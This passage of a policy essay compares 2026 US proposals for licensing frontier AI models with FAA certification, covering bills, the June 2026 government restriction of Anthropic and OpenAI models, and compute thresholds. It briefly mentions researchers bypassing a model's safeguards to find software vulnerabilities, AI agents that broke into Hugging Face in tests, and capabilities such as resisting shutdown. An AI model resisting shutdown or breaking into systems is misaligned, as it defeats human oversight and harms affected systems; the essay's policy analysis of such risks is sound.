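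Khan's most practical criticism is about the timing of OpenAI's proposal, which would have Congress adopt the common elements of state laws and then override the states. Congress can do that in a day, but researchers have no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would have to develop those methods later with the companies it evaluates. If Congress displaced state laws first, developers could spend years under neither system. Some existing duties would disappear, because SB 53 is already in force.

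She also doubts that private assessors are the obvious choice. With roughly five companies at the frontier, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent than a new auditing industry.

### A ban, a department and a permit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the government the widest power to block. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on September 23, and the House version is H.R. 10538. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models.

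After the pause, companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models and a separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the secretary would decide which models count as advanced and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Developers would have to give the department access to their computer systems and data centers.

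The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to Salvador's two gates, but it would bar approval of a whole class of systems, however good the developer's evidence. The FAA, by contrast, must issue a certificate to any manufacturer whose design meets the requirements. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

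What the government could block depends largely on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have changed. Their September 3 summary included systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might have covered some models already on sale. By the day they introduced the bill, they described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

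The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the bill more broadly. Its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the ability to enter secured systems without permission and the ability to keep running despite an attempted shutdown among the bill's criteria for superintelligence. The sponsors' release describes these as dangerous capabilities that the department would require a developer to remove. On the sponsors' account, the developer of the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have to remove such capabilities, but on Crowell & Moring's, the department might have to require that the agents be destroyed.

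### Charters for companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal released a different plan, the National AI Charter Act, on October 1. It is a framework without bill text, and its licensing system is modeled on the one for national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to do business. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, and companies of any size would have to seek approval again every ten years.

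The charter applies to the company, but Jayapal would also require approval for high-risk systems. Before releasing one, a developer would have to show that it is safe through testing in an isolated government facility. Federal inspectors could later directly order an emergency shutdown. Approving both companies and systems is closer to the FAA's practice of approving airlines and aircraft designs separately than licensing models alone would be.

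Other conditions have little to do with whether a model is safe. Companies could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Their boards would have to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and they would have to pay for copyrighted material. FAA applicants must meet technical requirements, and airlines must also show competent management, but Jayapal would also use the license to change the structure of the industry.

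Her requirement of congressional approval could be the weakest part of the framework. An agency can check a company's evidence against a list of requirements and explain a refusal, and the company can challenge that explanation. Congress doesn't have to explain its votes, so requiring its approval would invite the favoritism that Amodei wanted to prevent, and the largest companies can afford the most lobbyists. The framework also doesn't define an AI company, so a bank or hospital that develops its own software can't tell whether it would need a charter.

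### How the proposals compare with an FAA certificate

The table compares each proposal with five features of a type certificate. It includes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2026, because critics often compare Anthropic's draft with it. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Approval required beforehand | Published standard | Applicant must prove compliance | Regulator makes its own finding | Power to withdraw |
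|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei's essay | Unclear; tests are mandatory | Promised | Unclear | Yes, drawing on outside tests | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | No | Partly: a list of violations | Partly: must publish evidence | Optional | Yes, in extreme cases |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | Partly: harm levels | No | Yes, but a judge decides | Only through a court |
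| OpenAI's blueprint | No; evaluation only | To be developed | No | Yes, without power to act on it | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | No | Partly: imminent catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes, by emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, for development and deployment | To be written | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Yes, for companies and high-risk systems | To be written | Yes | Yes | Yes |

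None of the proposals has a published standard comparable to Part 25, the FAA's code for airliners. Anthropic's harm levels define when the government may intervene, but not what a developer must build or which test it must pass. This gap matters most for the two proposals that require approval beforehand. Without a standard, the Department of Artificial Intelligence could refuse or approve every application, and neither would be easy to challenge. The pause would also last until the department had written its rules, so a slow start or a lack of money could extend it for years.

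The companies' proposals avoid that problem by letting models go ahead by default. This lets the proposals take effect sooner, but it leaves the public exposed when the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

### Self-interest and strength

Critics of Anthropic's draft say that its harm levels are high and that the company is writing rules it would have to follow, The News International reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. One likely reason is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act without first going to a judge, as the table shows.

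In July, Newsquawk relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The dispute was over whether the Commerce Department should have a continuing power to seek injunctions, or whether developers should mainly have to disclose risks. The account relies on unnamed sources and does not specify exactly what Anthropic objected to.

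OpenAI would benefit from its blueprint too, because it would gain one national set of rules and keep the final decision on every release. Khan observes that the blueprint's definition of safety covers catastrophic risks but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which create continuing costs for a company that sells products. She finds this narrow focus defensible, since catastrophic risks are the worst dangers, but also convenient for OpenAI.

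The self-interest charge doesn't apply equally to everyone in the industry. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop much of their own work. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz, speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Some insiders therefore take the danger seriously enough to act against their financial interests, though it is unclear from these endorsements how many of their colleagues agree.

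Other critics think these proposals go too far or can't work. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says he is generally cautious about new regulation. He asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit, since it is unclear whether an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program would break the law. He also expects the government to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. He is much more supportive of specific requirements for training security, such as isolation and monitoring for unauthorized agents, because a regulator could check them.

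Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports Jayapal's charters. She compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must accept conditions set in the public interest before they can open. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called in November for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

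### Congress in early December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. As of December 1, their majorities were at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends must be reintroduced in the new one, which meets in January 2027.

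No proposal in the table had become law. Tom's Guide described the Sanders–Casar bill as still in committee after its September introduction. Jayapal had not introduced her framework, and Anthropic's bill remained a private draft. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

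Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and make developers disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. These changes would bring in more information, but none of those reported would require approval before release. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, a bipartisan group of House members, released an outline of another bill in November.

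Progressive Democrats wanted to move quickly. Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day one". Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. But the party's leaders had not yet decided which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority.

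The Democrats' majorities are also too small to pass a licensing law without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development and could veto the bill. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, overriding the veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

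## What happened when Washington held back models without a licensing law?

In June 2026, the Trump administration kept new models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the open market for two to three weeks. No law required a license to release them. Officials restricted Anthropic's models through an export-control letter and OpenAI's through a request.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on AI security on May 21. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump delayed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to reports cited by TechTarget.

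Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. Agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

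Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the disclaimer didn't prevent an agency from restricting a model in some other way. The order also gives companies no rights that they can enforce in court.

Agencies had until August 1 to design the test and the voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model. So developers had no finished process to follow in June.

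### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security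 concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the government removed a product over capabilities that customers could still get elsewhere, but Anthropic was defending its own model.

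Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law allowed this. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered all foreign nationals. Giving a foreigner source code can count as an export even on American soil, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its code or weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign company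 might use those answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, that reply is weak because the department's own rules don't treat potential access to technology as an export.

On June 26, Commerce allowed a list of approved organizations to regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, which is why Spencer Fane says the shutdown lasted 18 days and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says 19.

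By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to major new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire.

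### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on June 26. The first group had 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had accepted the limits because it thought they were the best route to a wide release within weeks, but that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

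CAISI, the federal testing office, examined the model further, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases belonged entirely to the companies.

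The official's account may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce force a competitor's models offline. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route.

### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the executive order had in effect created a licensing system that companies could not refuse. (He noted that the essay did not express OpenAI's views.) He complained mainly that nobody, including the officials who would grant permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He expected those officials to keep refusing public releases until they had a safety standard.

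The government approved both companies' models within weeks, before the August deadline for the framework. Ball was wrong about how long the refusals would last, but the approvals strengthen his complaint, because a developer planning its next model still couldn't learn from published rules what had satisfied the government.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger federal rules, similarly describes the two interventions as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The description fits Anthropic's case almost literally, since Commerce imposed a license requirement and could grant exceptions. OpenAI had no such legal duty, so its case is better described as pressure backed by a credible threat.

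The administration did have a serious reason to act, because officials feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. A source told Axios that the government had intervened with GPT-5.6 because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". Ball considered the security concerns legitimate, and De Mooy accepted that reviewing such models before release was reasonable, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Anthropic also supported letting the government block unsafe models, as long as a statute set out a fair process.

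GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in later in July made the administration's concern more credible. But the break-in was an accident in OpenAI's own tests, and a review that decides only which customers may use a model would not have prevented it.

### The secret framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, although they too need to know which models the government might review (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

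Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the government's secrecy. Its columnist thought the government had little to hide because nobody yet knew how to certify a model as safe, and he compared this with aviation in the 1920s. In his view, the review was useful in practice because it gave the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, which it might reasonably keep private. That is a good reason to let officials see a model early, but it is a weaker reason to let them decide in secret who may buy it.

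By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, which it still had not done when CBS News covered the dispute that month (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

It is unclear whether officials held back any later model between July and December. Private requests and "is informed" letters do not have to be made public, and De Mooy noted reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The administration was also pursuing a separate voluntary accord with leading AI companies. On December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers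 of AI accord on Thursday*.

### How the FAA would have handled it

| | FAA type certification | The interventions of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published rules, and a list of requirements for each design | No published criteria |
| Deadline | Five years for an airliner applicant, but no fixed limit for the FAA | Up to 30 days in the voluntary review, which wasn't ready; no stated limit on the export controls |
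| Reasons | A requirement the design fails to meet, or an unsafe feature | No specific details in the letter to Anthropic |
| Appeal | To the NTSB if the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate | No published appeal process, according to critics |
| Equal treatment | The same code for every manufacturer | A letter to one company and a request to another |

The FAA can also act within a day, as it did with the 737-9s, but in that case the airlines knew which panel was the problem and what inspection would get their aircraft flying again. Anthropic had to work out the problem from verbal evidence and a report it believed was behind the order against it.

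The government can't publish every test of a model's hacking abilities, because developers could train models to pass and attackers might learn from the details. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the testing methods secret. Export rules for encryption long had a public threshold, so companies could look up the key lengths that brought a product under control.

The FAA is a poor model for developers that want a quick answer, because an airliner can't carry passengers until its review is finished. Ball argued that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. De Mooy would instead set a maximum review period and let the developer release the model when it expired, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This rule would protect companies from a slow agency, but if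 the agency were short of staff, it would expose the public to models whose review was unfinished.

The government's power to choose customers harmed equal treatment most. The FAA doesn't decide which airlines may buy a newly certified aircraft, although each airline needs its own certificate. By August, according to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations had early access to restricted models under unpublished criteria. Large companies can lobby for access more easily than university laboratories can. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone.

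### For or against a licensing statute

Supporters of a formal agency can argue that the government already has the power critics accuse them of wanting to create. Officials withdrew a model worldwide in one evening, although Congress had passed no licensing law for AI. A statute could at least require officials to publish their criteria, explain refusals and respond to appeals. ARI wants mandatory standards and a clearly defined procedure for restricting models, so that enforcement doesn't depend on "political whims".

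Opponents can draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. Export law already provided for the State, Defense and Energy departments to review license applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter didn't require that review. A licensing agency could likewise follow its rules in ordinary cases and use an emergency exception against a company the president disliked. It would also have clear legal authority, whereas Commerce had to rely on a doubtful reading of export law. Because there is no detailed safety code for AI, the agency's first rules would probably be vague enough to leave officials much of the discretion they had in June.

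Court review alone would not remove that danger. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the export controls on June 23, eleven days after Commerce imposed them, and Commerce lifted them a week later. A developer could lose most of a model's profitable life before a court ruled, so a statute would need to require a hearing within days.

The first argument is stronger, because rejecting a licensing law would leave the government's existing powers in place. But a new law would help only if it also limited those powers. Otherwise, a developer could pass the new agency's review and still receive an export letter. Anthropic's later draft bill addresses this by letting only a federal court halt a model.

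On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a mandatory review in the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give developers the firm time limit they lacked in June, but it would not protect them from another sudden shutdown unless Congress also restricted Commerce's use of export letters.

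## Can an agency license a general-purpose technology?

The FAA can list what an airliner must be able to do because an airliner has a known purpose, which is to carry people or cargo between airports within the operating limits in its type certificate. A frontier model has no comparable purpose. The same model may draft a contract and look for security flaws in a hospital's network, and its developer may not have planned for either use. Critics of licensing conclude that an agency can't approve a model as safe, because its safety depends on what people do with it.

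In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, describe the problem as one of testing. They call general-purpose models "taskless", a term they take from other researchers. A test before sale works best when it imitates real use. Engineers design crash tests to reproduce common collisions, but a regulator doesn't know which uses of a model to reproduce when customers are still discovering them.

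### The case against a new agency

Soon after the Senate hearing of May 2023, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* that the United States has always managed without a dedicated regulator for technologies with many uses, such as computers, software and consumer electronics. Instead, the paper argued, the country has relied on court decisions, consumer protection law, competition, and rules for particular applications such as medical devices.

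R Street also argued that Congress creates agencies to gather expertise that the government lacks. It conceded that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argued that judging the risks of AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging them in music or games, and that dozens of agencies already have expertise in their own fields. R Street said an agency responsible for every use of AI would be a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

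The historical claim has at least one exception. The FCC limits the radio emissions of almost any electronic device, including the talking toy its former chairman described for Brookings. The FCC doesn't need to know what a device is for, because it is controlling one hazard that many devices share. An AI agency could work the same way if it looked only for a few dangers in the model itself. It would then need only the core technical expertise that R Street concedes is common to all AI, so R Street's argument is much stronger against an economy-wide regulator than against a narrow one.

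Reason expected Altman's agency to withhold large benefits and add very little safety, and it concentrated on the harm from delay. It said that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient, and that people die waiting. Companies spend most of those years on their own research and trials, although they run many of the trials because the FDA requires them. Reason also blamed nuclear regulation for deaths from the pollution that reactors would have prevented. Existing law already applies to many harms from AI, so a patient could sue for malpractice over bad advice from a medical system, but a malpractice suit is little use against an attacker who has used a model to make a pathogen.

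The former FCC chairman made the more practical objection that a license for the largest companies would leave out the many smaller models that anyone can download for free, and he expected "pirate AI" to follow. In his time at the FCC, one pirate radio station consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC finds such stations with vehicles that trace their signals. A model running on a private computer sends out no such signal, so an AI agency would have a harder time finding it.

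He nevertheless called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He would drop the license but keep the standards and a new federal agency to develop and enforce them. The standards would apply to everyone who offers AI and would address its effects, such as fraud and discrimination. They would cover a small company with a harmful product, which a license for frontier models would miss. They would do less about a model that can help make a weapon, especially if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies after an agency finds a violation.

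### Where approval regulation fits badly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly if a government applied it "simplistically", and they identify four areas of weak fit.

One is the difficulty of defining the product, because a developer can change a model's filters, tools or standing instructions overnight.

Another difficulty is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign a probability to an outcome. The FAA can limit how often engines shut down in flight because airlines have flown enough hours to measure the rate. No such record exists for a model escaping its developer's control. An agency could ask for more experiments, but it would have trouble saying how many were enough.

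Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the risks may be transmissible. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the people who take it, and they or their doctors can weigh the danger against the benefit. But a model that writes hacking tools may harm people who have never used it, so an agency can't rely only on a trial of the model's users.

Finally, FAA-style licensing is a weak fit because several organizations share the work of developing and using a model, as in the earlier hospital example, and a single applicant can't answer for all of them.

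These problems are warnings about how to design a license, and Carpenter and Ezell don't treat them all as permanent. They expect better testing and evaluation methods to overcome some of them, and they want governments to experiment and to learn from other forms of AI regulation. That leaves room for approval regulation later. *Certified Safe*, which cites their work, still calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends getting several preparations under way first.

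Guha and colleagues ask whether a government could carry out a licensing scheme. Their best evidence comes from the FDA, which already licenses medical devices that use AI. It had approved 950 of them by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. An agency can therefore license AI when each product has a stated medical purpose.

Updates are hard to regulate even for medical AI with a defined purpose. A diagnostic system may work less well after a few years, or on patients unlike those in its training data, so forbidding changes can make it less safe. The FDA has begun to let manufacturers describe certain future changes in their original application and, if it approves the plan, make those changes without applying again. The plan can't cover a move to a different group of patients. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timelines would suit frontier models. Such a plan also requires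 a fixed purpose against which to judge each change, which a frontier model lacks.

Critics also doubt that a licensing agency would work in practice. It would need scarce technical staff to write criteria, review applications and catch violators. It would overlap with regulators that already have expertise in their own fields, and a developer could move abroad to avoid it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier summary of the research, recommends mandatory reports of harmful incidents and government-supervised outside audits over licensing. These would give the government information about the risks without requiring a large new staff.

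Licensing may also regulate the wrong thing. In 2023, students at MIT asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic and got a list of four pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might prevent more attacks than a license for language models. Their comparison is weak evidence about models released since, which are far more capable, but a government can tighten controls on suppliers whether or not it licenses models. Such controls don't help against cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory.

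### Narrowing the license

Supporters of licensing can answer much of this objection by requiring licenses only for the largest models. This avoids a problem the AI Now Institute raised about the boundaries of the AI industry. If every company that develops AI for its own use counts, then Walmart is an AI company. A compute threshold would exclude Walmart unless it trained a very large model.

The agency could also limit its review to a few catastrophic risks, such as the four Amodei lists. It would test, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and would not try to list everything else the model might do. Similarly, the FAA checks that an airliner can fly safely but does not ask why each passenger is traveling. This answers most of the "taskless" objection, but not Carpenter and Ezell's point about uncertainty, because a danger missing from the list would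 get no review. The agency would need the power to add to the list.

Everything else would stay with existing regulators. The FDA would keep medical devices, and the agencies responsible for lending, cars and employment would handle AI in their own fields. R Street also wants existing agencies to regulate uses of AI, and would strengthen them where they have gaps. A narrow license could therefore be compatible with most of R Street's recommendations. The remaining disagreement would be over whether a model can be dangerous enough to need review before anyone has chosen a use for it. That is more plausible for hacking and biological weapons than for biased hiring, where an employer's decisions are part of the harm.

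### How many models each threshold would catch

The plan to license only the largest models depends on there being few of them. The research group Epoch AI publishes a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers, seven of them American. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold. Its estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

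Many of these figures are rough because developers often publish no training details. Where Epoch has to infer computation from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For eight models it gives no estimate. A licensing agency could require developers to report the true figures, but Congress would have to choose the threshold without them.

Anthropic's proposal adds financial tests to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Those tests would almost certainly cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and probably ByteDance and Huawei. Aramco, Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai are harder to judge. These estimates are based on company size, since few of the companies report AI revenue and research spending separately.

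| Test | Models on Epoch's list | Developers | Projected number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 12 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 of the 25 with a numerical estimate | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 |
| 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's financial tests | About 24 to 26 | About 6 to 8 | No projection available |

The financial tests would cut the number of developers an agency has to supervise by a third to a half, but the number of models it has to examine by only about a quarter, because the richest companies train most of the models.

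The projection for the lower threshold comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the one for the higher threshold from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch's middle scenario assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Its slower scenario gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, and its faster scenario gives about 80.

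In the middle scenario, the total rises from about 30 models to 235 in three years, or nearly 70 new models a year. *Certified Safe* expected its agency to receive only a few projects a year. The FDA's 221 devices show that an agency can process more than that, but a single-purpose hospital device takes much less testing than a frontier model. An agency's real workload could also be heavier, because Epoch counts only new training runs of notable, publicly known models and leaves out versions that developers make by further training an existing model.

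A test based on a company's size can miss a dangerous model. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in 2023, would require a license only for "dominant" platforms with enough users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. Revenue is also a poor guide to how capable companies' models are across countries. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Yet one of them, Z.ai, makes some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

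Several critics also argue that licensing favors the leading companies. R Street expects them to help write the rules and raise their rivals' costs, and Brookings describes a license as a "golden ticket". Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where bringing a new product to market costs a median of $1.141 billion and competition is limited. AI Now adds that drug companies' fees pay for about 65 percent of the FDA's work, which gives the companies influence over the agency. Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts small companies, which lack the computing power to reach the frontier anyway. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch's estimate, so the cost of a license would be minor by comparison. This reply holds only while the threshold stays near the frontier. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will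 cover companies for which the cost of a license is a serious burden.

### How a fixed line erodes

The Biden administration's 2023 reporting rule set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which AI Now noted was just above the largest model then in use. Grok-3 crossed it in February 2025, most of a year earlier than the growth rate in *Certified Safe* implied. The threshold has since had two opposite faults: it covers more models every year, and it misses abilities that developers have learned to produce with less computation.

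The second fault is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. (The forecast in *Certified Safe* implies that the cost falls about 3.5-fold a year, partly because chips get cheaper.) If the ability first takes C FLOP, it will slip below a threshold of T FLOP after

t = ln(C/T) / ln 3

years. An ability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below 10^26 after about a year and a half, and below 10^25 after about three and a half. From then on, a developer could produce it without applying for a license.

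Training computation also doesn't account for everything that makes a model capable. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 use extra computation when answering, which is one reason Epoch can't estimate their training computation from their test scores. Developers can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of its training. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post by the technology company noze, quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. A rule that applied only to new base models would have missed the improvement. *Certified Safe* avoids this by counting all the training behind a model, but this results in more applications.

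An agency could raise the computation threshold for licensing as the largest training runs grow. In Epoch's middle scenario, only about 11 models in 2030 will use more than a tenth as much computation as the largest training run. Eleven reviews a year is manageable, compared with nearly 70 under a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. But a rising threshold would exempt developers from licensing just as a dangerous ability became affordable for many others to copy.

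A better rule would use computation to decide which developers must report to the agency, and test results to decide which models need a license. A smaller model would then need a license if it matched the dangerous abilities of a model already under license. Altman preferred a similar capability threshold in 2023, though he admitted that such a threshold is harder to write than one based on computation. Congress would also have to give the agency clear power to change the threshold. AI Now explains that, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A developer could therefore challenge a new threshold that the statute didn't plainly allow.

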